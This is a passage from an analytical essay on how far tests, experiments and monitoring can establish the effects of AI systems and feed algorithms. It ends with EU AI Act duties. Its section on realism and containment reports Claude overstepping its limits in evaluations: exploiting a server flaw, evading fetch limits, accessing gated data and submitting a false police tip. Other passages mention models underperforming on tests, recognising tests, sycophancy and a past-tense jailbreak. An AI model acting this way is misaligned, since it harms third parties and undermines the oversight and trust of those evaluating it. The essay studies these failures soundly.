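Many people took these results as evidence that the algorithm was not to blame for polarisation. However, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during the chronological-feed experiment. These "break glass" measures were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta’s Break Glass Measures*. The control group therefore had an unusually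 restrictive version of the algorithm for part of the study, and the published paper did not mention this.

Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent after the election. The original study had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Suppose that the emergency changes caused the whole 24 per cent fall and applied throughout the experiment. If the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithmic feed was at 59, and without the changes it would have been at

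59/0.76 = 78.

On these assumptions, the normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been about half as large. The real difference could be larger or smaller. A surge of false claims after the election may have hidden some of the changes' effect, but the changes covered only part of the experiment, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

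The criticism does less to undermine the finding on polarisation, because nobody has shown that the normal algorithm would have produced a different result. But it still means the experiment didn't test the normal algorithm throughout. Michael Wagner, an academic who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

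### Newer experiments that found effects

Researchers have done most of the more recent studies without the platforms' help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

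Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this method to three platforms and five new rankings. One ranking favoured posts showing curiosity or compassion, and another added reliable news. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one, without changing the algorithm.

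| Experiment | Users and length | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook, 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X, 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X, 7 days after a 3-day baseline | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer, 2.5 degrees colder with more |
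| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit, 6 months | Five rankings meant to reduce division or inform | Down by 0.03 standard deviations; gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. The effect is also so small that if one person were picked at random from each of Stray and colleagues' two groups, the one with the new ranking would be less polarised only about 51 per cent of the time. Polarisation was one of ten outcomes they had planned to test, only three of which changed significantly, so the result needs repeating.

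The experiments also changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all content from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs, and political content made up only about 7 per cent of what the typical Facebook user saw. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the hostile political posts from the feeds of people who saw a lot of politics. One would expect a larger effect from this, but its margin of error runs from almost nothing to 4 degrees, and they measured it just after a week of treatment.

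Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 42.5 per cent of their top policy priorities were ones that Republicans favour, compared with 37.8 per cent among those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalty did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who started with it.

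They suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then keep appearing in the chronological feed. If so, the 2020 experiments could have found no effect from switching the algorithm off even if it had already changed people's views. This is plausible, but the two groups differed from the start. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and they may respond to the algorithm differently from everyone else.

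It also matters which outcome a study measures. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that gave 2,000 partisan Bluesky users one of three custom feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed that ranked posts by engagement amplified contentious content and moral outrage, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* argues that this amplification distorts users' sense of how others discuss politics. A feed could plausibly make opponents seem more hostile than they are without changing how much users dislike them.

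### How one user's feed affects another's

All of these experiments compared people with different feeds on the same platform. That comparison can miss much of the effect if one person's feed changes what other people see or do, a problem statisticians call interference.

Let *zᵢ* be 1 if user *i* has the new feed and 0 if they have the old one, and let *z₋ᵢ* stand for everyone else's feeds. The user's outcome, such as their polarisation, is then Yᵢ(*zᵢ*, *z₋ᵢ*). A simple experiment assumes that *z₋ᵢ* makes no difference. The effect of changing the feed for everyone is

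the average of Yᵢ(1, all others 1) − Yᵢ(0, all others 0).

An experiment on a few thousand people instead estimates

the average of Yᵢ(1, nearly all others 0) − Yᵢ(0, nearly all others 0).

Suppose polarisation averages 60 points when everyone has the old feed. Having the new feed lowers a person's own score by 1 point. If everyone had it, people would also write fewer provocative posts because these no longer reached a large audience, and this would lower everyone's score by another 4 points. With a share *p* of users on the new feed, the score is

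Y = 60 − *z* − 4*p*.

| Share of users on the new feed | Score with the new feed | Score with the old feed | Difference in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 59 | 60 | 1 |
| Half | 57 | 58 | 1 |
| All | 55 | No such users | Cannot be calculated |

The full effect is 5 points, but the experiment measures only 1. Including more people doesn't help, because even with half of all users on the new feed, the change in what people write benefits both groups equally and so doesn't appear in the difference between them. If provocative authors instead responded to a smaller audience by posting twice as much, a change that looked helpful in an experiment might do harm when everyone had it.

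Interference can be much larger than the direct effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment in which Facebook showed users messages encouraging them to vote in the 2010 US congressional elections. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote. The researchers also compared friends of people who had received the message with friends of those who hadn't, and estimated that it indirectly led another 280,000 people to vote, nearly all of them close friends of recipients. An analysis that ignored friends would have missed more than four-fifths of the additional votes.

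Nobody knows how much of feed ranking's effect experiments miss. In the 2020 experiments, as Iyer notes, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked by the algorithm. Milli and colleagues note that if users had already learned to write posts that the algorithm ranks highly, the chronological feed in their own comparison would be full of such posts too, and the difference between the two feeds would understate the algorithm's influence. This is the same problem as in performative prediction, where using a model changes the data. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because users would adapt what they post, but their experiment could not test this.

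### Experiments that could measure the full effect

Researchers therefore still disagree about the effects of Facebook's 2018 change and similar rankings, years after billions of people began using them. The small effects found in experiments are compatible with either a small or a large effect on society. Researchers also disagree about the effects on false beliefs, and *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* describes the experimental evidence as mixed.

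The most direct remedy is to randomise whole communities instead of individuals. A platform could choose 100 towns whose residents mostly interact with people in their own town, and give the new feed to everyone in half of them, chosen at random. In the example, if people saw posts only from their own town, the towns would average 55 and 60 points, and the experiment would measure the full effect of 5. If a fifth of what people saw came from the other towns in the experiment, the averages would be 55.4 and 59.6, and the measured effect would be 4.2.

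Comparing towns rather than individuals makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. Suppose researchers survey 200 people in each of 100 towns, and differences between towns account for 2 per cent of the variation in polarisation. The 20,000 answers then carry about as much information as 20,000/(1 + 199 × 0.02), or roughly 4,000, from unrelated people. Such a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a community-wide effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, three times the size of Stray and colleagues' result. It would probably miss an effect the same size as theirs.

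Researchers can refine the experiment by giving the new feed to nobody in some towns, half the residents in others and everyone in the rest. Residents who keep the old feed would score 60 in towns where nobody has the new one and 58 in towns where half do. Since their own feeds are the same, the 2-point difference must come from other people's feeds.

Neither design would measure how national newspapers or politicians respond, because they write for the whole country. To study them, a platform could introduce a ranking in one country at a time, in random order, and compare each country with those that don't have it yet. With so few countries, only a large effect would be detectable. The platform could also choose some publishers at random, score their posts by the new rules in everyone's feed, and see whether those publishers start to write differently.

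Only the platforms can run most of these experiments. Bluesky is a partial exception because outsiders can build feeds for it, and could in principle offer the same feed to a whole community. Data from other platforms has become harder to get. Bagchi and colleagues note that X and Reddit have restricted researchers' access, and that the Facebook data set they used was last updated in 2022.

No new experiment can fully measure the effect of the 2018 change, because publishers have had years to adapt to it and users have chosen whom to follow partly based on what the ranking showed them. Switching back now would measure the effect of removing the system after it has already influenced both groups.

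## What testing before release can establish

Facebook could hardly have learned from a small test how publishers would respond to its new ranking, but OpenAI could have measured GPT-4o's sycophancy in an afternoon. A test result alone supports claims only about the behaviour the testers measured, on inputs and under conditions like those they used.

Several of the earlier failures came from applying a sound result to a purpose or to cases for which it had not been tested. Hospitals used an accurate forecast of cost to find sick patients, and Amsterdam relied on a correction that had worked on old applications to work on new ones.

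### The rule of three

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 conversations and finds no harmful answers. Let p be the unknown share of conversations in which the chatbot gives one. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So

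p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the developer would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. With a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, a service with a billion conversations could still produce 300,000 harmful answers.

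| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful answers this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 100 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But if the true rate were one in 100,000, the service would give 10,000 harmful answers, and a test of 10,000 conversations would miss the problem nine times out of ten. The bound also covers only failures that the grader recognises. If the grader overlooks half of all failures, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/n.

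Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test result should shift belief between two possible rates of harmful answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, is 77 per cent as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps distinguish them. If the two rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the same result is nearly 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Safety benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, and Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

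### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that each test is a random draw from real use. Suppose 2 per cent of real conversations run to more than 100 messages, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer in 5 per cent of those and in no others. That makes a million harmful answers in a billion conversations. A developer who tests only short conversations will find none. After 10,000 such tests, the rule gives an upper bound of 300,000 harmful answers per billion conversations, less than a third of the true number. A million short tests would lower the bound to 3,000, even further from the true number.

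By contrast, 60 long conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault. Targeted tests are efficient, but someone has to think of the target. To estimate the effect on the overall failure rate, the developer also needs to know how common the targeted situation is. If 300 long conversations reveal no fault, that gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate in such conversations. Since these make up 2 per cent of use, they add at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

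Tests that resemble each other provide less evidence than their number suggests. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, and the wording seldom changes the result, the 10,000 tests provide little more evidence than 100 would, so the bound is near 3 per cent. The tests with simulated patients in the Oxford-led study of medical chatbots had this weakness, because repeated attempts at the same scenario usually ended the same way.

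Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, is the most targeted form of testing. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. An unsuccessful campaign is therefore nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. With a fixed list of prompts, testers would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But a campaign that would succeed against 90 per cent of both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence either way. To know which kind of campaign they have, testers must also try it on a model they have other grounds to consider safe.

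### The gap between evaluations and real-world performance

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how general-purpose AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. It gives three reasons for this gap.

Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to test. A model can often answer multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, which inflates its score. In experiments, some models have done worse on evaluations than in other settings, so a low score on a test of a dangerous skill doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

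Even a valid benchmark score may not predict how a model behaves in use. When researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm or empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were nevertheless similar to those of more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

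Finally, people use these systems in too many ways for testers to anticipate every failure. For example, researchers got past safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

The evidence for monitoring real use is uneven. Researchers found the warm models' errors in a study, so a developer could look for them before release, although Bengio and colleagues infer from these models that some harms surface only in deployment. The standard benchmarks were not suited to finding those errors. Developers can also test for the past-tense trick easily once somebody has thought of it. The medical interactions are stronger evidence for monitoring, because a fault that occurs once in 50,000 answers would appear about six times in 300,000, while a benchmark of 1,000 questions would miss it 98 per cent of the time.

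Some models can also recognise a test, and may behave differently in one than in real use.

### Realism and containment

More realistic tests would narrow the gap, but they can cause harm themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. It also submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone.

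Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one incident. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form as if it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police first learned of it from Anthropic in October. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

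Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), Anthropic will not restore access until it is confident it can monitor and control its agents. The company also acknowledged that its alignment training, which is meant to make Claude behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use.

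Disconnecting the evaluation from the live web protects website owners, who never agreed to take part in a test. But it also removes the conditions in which the behaviour appeared, so a clean result would be weak evidence about how Claude behaves when connected. A silent trial of a sepsis model avoids this conflict because nobody sees the scores and they change nothing, whereas an agent has to act on something before testers can see what it does.

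As a compromise, testers could let a model read live pages but block it from submitting forms. This would have stopped the false tip, but it might not have stopped the other behaviours, because a web address can carry information or commands. Testers could also build working copies of websites, or use real ones with the owners' permission. Either would be safer, but the copies would probably lack the unexpected flaws and barriers that Claude got round, and few owners are likely to volunteer a site with a fault they don't know about.

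### Proposals for better tests

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends that organisations begin by writing down how they will use a system and what they need to know about it. In its example, a rail operator is considering software that ranks job applicants. Managers might ask whether it saves staff time or creates more work, and whether staff rely on it too heavily. The evaluators turn each concern into something they can observe. They also note whether they can answer the question from the system's outputs alone or need to watch people use it. For example, a test of the ranking alone would not show whether recruiters simply favour whoever comes first on the list.

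This method should help testers choose better inputs and conditions. However, it only covers planning how to collect evidence, and a hypothetical example can't show that organisations using it catch more faults. It also suits a hiring tool better than a chatbot. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that developers may not foresee many uses of a general-purpose model. They recommend that suppliers disclose who receives their models, and that businesses building products on those models evaluate them in their own settings.

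Developers can also state in advance what failure rate a test could detect. The developer in the earlier example might announce that 10,000 conversations have a 95 per cent chance of revealing any failure that occurs at least three times in 10,000. That would make it harder to present a clean result as proof of safety. The calculation can also show that a planned test is not worth running. Kaur finds that when a harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. This is a demanding comparison, since a clean result would be about four times as likely if the true rate were zero as if it were 1.4 in 100,000. But Kaur is right that developers need other kinds of evidence about very rare harms. A sample-size calculation also cannot show whether the prompts resemble real use.

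Testing with users is the most direct way to learn how people phrase questions, misread answers and ignore warnings. Bengio and colleagues list field-testing, in which evaluators study a system in its real operating environment, as a complement to tests of the model. But user studies are usually too small to rule out rare harms. If a study had 1,298 participants, as the Oxford-led one did, and none came to serious harm, the rate could still be as high as 0.23 per cent by the rule of three, or 230,000 people among 100 million users. Short studies also miss gradual changes such as loss of skill, and studies that give only a few people a new system miss most of the interference between users.

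Simulation is cheap and puts nobody at risk, so developers can repeat dangerous situations thousands of times. PredPol's developers could have used it to see how a feedback loop might develop. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions. The simulated patients in the Oxford-led study did better than real people, and running more simulations would have measured the simulated patients' performance more precisely without correcting that difference.

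People's working habits are especially hard to simulate without studying them first. Holmes and colleagues accept that language models can help draft a list of concerns, but say that learning about informal workarounds and time pressure typically requires talking to the people involved. Developers could compare a simulation with a small study of real users before relying on it, but a simulation that matches people on one task may still be wrong about another.

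Independent evaluators have no launch date to meet, and they may ask questions that a developer has overlooked or avoided. Outsiders found the faults in the health-care algorithm, Epic's first sepsis model and the products tested in *Gender Shades*. Raman and colleagues note that well-publicised audits have occasionally led companies to change their models, but disclosure doesn't guarantee this.

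But outsiders often lack the information they need. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, safety problems and internal test results. Leading companies also have more capable models in-house than the public can use. Outside help can also introduce mistakes. In an earlier incident, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Using outside testers also does not change the statistical bound that 10,000 clean tests place on the failure rate.

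### Were the failures foreseeable?

These proposals assume that developers want to find faults. On another view, most serious failures were foreseeable, but nobody looked for them because the organisations involved had little to gain from doing so. Bengio and colleagues explain that harm from AI often falls on people other than the company's customers, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace. They add that a company that postpones a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. If incentives are the main problem, legal duties to test and monitor would do more good than better statistics.

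Several cases fit this view. Researchers had known for decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Home Office tests had found differences in false matches three years before the public heard about them, and OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy long before the April update. The false murder tip was also foreseeable, at least in general terms, because a model that carries out tasks on randomly selected live web pages will eventually reach a form whose submission has real consequences.

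Other failures are harder to blame on incentives. Experts surveyed in advance did not predict that training a model on insecure code would make it broadly misaligned. Amsterdam had strong reasons to avoid another welfare scandal and tested its model more thoroughly than most organisations do, yet the bias still reversed in the pilot. Facebook could have guessed that publishers would adapt to its new ranking, but not how much divisive material would result.

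Hindsight also makes the right concern look more obvious than it was. Suppose reviewers raise 200 plausible concerns about a new system, and three turn out to be serious faults. The reviewers foresaw all three, but they also predicted 197 problems that never happened. If each concern takes one person a week to check, ten people would need 20 weeks to check them all. A company that checked the most likely concerns first can reasonably cite this workload in its defence. The defence is weak if the missing check would have taken an afternoon, or if the organisation already had a worrying result and carried on.

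The incentives view is therefore convincing for many of the best-known failures, but it has not been shown to hold for the majority of serious failures. Journalists and researchers can most easily expose faults that leave clear evidence in data, and developers could most easily have found those same faults. Slow or diffuse harms, which perhaps nobody foresaw, are less likely to become known.

The survey about insecure code suggests a fairer test. Before a major release, outside experts could record which faults they expect and how likely they think each one is. A year later, researchers could compare the list with what went wrong. Serious faults that no expert listed would count against the incentives view, while faults that experts rated likely and the developer never checked for would support it.

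## Staged release, monitoring and legal duties

Tests before release miss some effects, so organisations also need to be able to change course afterwards. David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is hard because, while a technology is new and easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, too many other technologies depended on the car. UK police forces had similarly come to depend on face searches by the time their chiefs tried to raise the match threshold.

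Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this, and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake's costs are small and easy to eliminate. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also recommended keeping several technologies available, so that society doesn't rely on any one of them.

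Croy objects that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of the likely mistakes. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. But few technologies are as unpredictable as the car was then, and Croy thinks developers can plan for the mistakes they have some reason to expect. Croy's argument fits AI well. Hospitals now know that doctors' suspicions can leak into a sepsis score, so they can budget to check for it. Before 2025 nobody had similar reason to worry about training a chatbot on insecure code.

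### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small group, measures the results, and widens access only if they are acceptable. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. Anyone could download the weights, so OpenAI could not withdraw a version after releasing it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

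Staff and volunteers who use a system first know they are trying something new, but they may not resemble later users. Leaving vulnerable people out of this group protects them at first, but the developer then learns how the system affects them only after many of them are using it.

The developer should also decide in advance what result will stop the release. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers in 2 of every 10,000 conversations, and the developer tries an update on 100,000 conversations. If the update doesn't change that rate, about 20 of those conversations should include harmful answers. The developer decides to stop the release if more than 30 do.

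| Effect of the update | Expected harmful answers | Chance that the rule stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1% |
| Rate rises by a quarter | 25 | 14% |
| Rate doubles | 40 | 94% |

The rule would usually catch a doubling but miss the smaller rise. With a million conversations and a limit of 235, the developer could catch the smaller rise about four times in five. Setting the limit beforehand matters because, once the results are in, staff may have a launch date to meet and pleased users to point to. The limit works only for harms that somebody measures. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update, for example, did not measure sycophancy.

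Withdrawing a system needs preparation too. Someone must have the authority to order it, the old version must still work, and staff must remember how to manage without the new one. Some effects remain even after withdrawal. For example, switching off a predictive policing system doesn't remove the skewed records created by the patrols it directed.

### Learning from people who did not agree to a test

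In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI argued that no company can predict every way people will use or abuse its technology, so it has to learn from real use to make its systems safer. It also argued that gradual release gives society the time it needs to adjust to more capable AI. The Nairobi clinics support the first point, since the neglected warnings there became apparent only during real visits.

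The objection is that users become test subjects without consenting. Patients in a medical trial normally have the risks explained to them and can refuse. Someone who opens a chatbot may not know that the company changed it that morning. Bystanders have even less choice. For example, people in a police photograph database can't avoid face recognition by declining to use it.

OpenAI's argument is sound for effects that appear only in real use, but it doesn't justify exposing people to faults, such as sycophancy, that a simple test would have found. Because users bear much of the harm while the company gets most of the information, OpenAI has a duty at least to tell users about changes and publish what it learns.

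EU law deals with part of this objection. Article 60 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. The people involved must give informed consent, with an exception for some police tests, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, extended this option to AI in several kinds of regulated product. These safeguards apply to formal tests, but not to ordinary commercial launches.

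A company could instead keep its strongest models for internal use only. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

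Using an AI model internally is still deployment, especially when the model writes a company's code and helps with its research. Keeping a model internal protects the public from its everyday mistakes, but it also gives outsiders little chance to find faults. This could be sensible as a temporary measure while a company fixes a known problem, but it is a poor permanent substitute for outside scrutiny.

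### What monitoring needs

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues for continuing to check a system after release because the data it receives may change, users may adapt to it, and people may find new uses for it. The paper adopts six categories of post-deployment monitoring from a NIST report: whether the system still works, whether the surrounding infrastructure is reliable, how people use the output, whether the system resists misuse, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. For example, a hospital can check from its own records whether a sepsis model still ranks patients well, but it also has to study the nurses to learn whether they act on the alerts.

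Monitoring needs a baseline from before the system was introduced. It also needs a comparison group, because other things may change at the same time. The Polish colonoscopy centres had a baseline but no comparison group.

A staged release can provide a comparison group at little extra cost. If a health authority introduces software in 40 hospitals, it can choose 20 at random to go first and compare them with the 20 still waiting. It can't make this comparison once all 40 have the software.

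Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity. The AI Act originally gave only developers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis to use such data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extends this basis to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. They may use the data only when strictly necessary and when other data won't work, and must delete it afterwards. The new rule permits these checks but does not require them. It mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as in the feedback loop in predictive policing.

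Vadlamani and colleagues explain that a company's own teams can inspect its training data and models, while outside researchers can usually only try inputs and look at the outputs. But the company has an interest in what its teams find. Regulators and trusted auditors can be given partial or full access, which seems the best compromise where commercial secrets are at stake.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

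Incident databases collect reports of harm from many systems. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news coverage, so it misses harms that no journalist hears about. US road safety regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these reports can be incomplete, unverified or duplicated, and that some companies have better access to crash information than others. The reports also lack a measure of exposure, such as the miles each company's cars have driven.

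Suppose company A reports 40 crashes and company B reports 10. These invented figures show what happens when the miles are added.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 40 | 10 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Crashes in cities | 35 | 10 |
| City miles | 5 million | 2 million |
| City crashes per million miles | 7 | 5 |

Company A recorded four times as many crashes as Company B, but B recorded more per mile. B drives only in cities, where crashes are more common, and A's crash rate in cities is higher than B's. With so few crashes, even that difference could easily be due to chance. If B also failed to record half its crashes, its true rate would be 10 per million miles, higher than A's rate in cities.

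Lin and colleagues cite a better kind of study, which compared crashes over 7.14 million miles in Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers. The comparison still depends on matching the roads and conditions, and it required mileage data from the company. It also covers too few miles to establish whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, by the rule of three, that its death rate was lower with 95% confidence.

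The same reasoning applies to chatbots, where exposure might be the number of conversations about suicide. A rise in reports after a well-publicised case would not show that harm had become more common. Incident reports are still useful for discovering new kinds of failure, because other developers can learn what to test for from a single well-documented case.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on "providers", which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and "deployers", which use them. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as deciding on welfare, credit or job applications, or because it is a regulated product, as many medical devices are, or a safety component of one.

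The Digital Omnibus postponed many of these duties. The table shows the position since it took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Providers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Monitoring a system in use (Article 26) | Deployers | The same dates |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
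| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Providers | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Serious-incident reporting (Article 73) | Providers | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

Risk management begins before release and continues while the system is in use. The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

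A fundamental rights impact assessment covers a particular use of a system. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe who will be affected, how they could be harmed, and how humans will oversee it. The deployer must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* gives complaint handling and redress as examples. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for AI products) and updates the assessment if circumstances change. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. Amsterdam would probably have had to do a fundamental rights impact assessment for its welfare model.

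Deployers must watch for risks once a system is in use. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a deployer who finds a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authority, and stop using the system. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link with their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the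 cause. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report, which may include a product recall.

These two duties have formally applied since August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains them. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duties probably have little effect before then. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

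The Act will also exempt many existing systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the Act will cover it only after a significant change to its design. The provider can go on selling new copies of the unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The exemption spares companies the cost of reworking established products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and put off major redesigns.

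Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards telling providers how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly delayed these demands without fixing them. People who want stronger protection can also object to the delay, because it postpones any evidence of whether the duties work.

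The duties also fit some harms better than others. A wrongful arrest after a false face match has a date and a victim, but if doctors who use AI gradually get worse at finding growths without it, no single patient's case would reveal the decline. A monitoring plan could detect it only if the plan measured the doctors' unaided work as well as the software's performance. ChatGPT and Facebook's feed are not normally high-risk systems under the Act, but separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models also require incident reports, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the wider risks of their services.

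### US rules for AI medical devices

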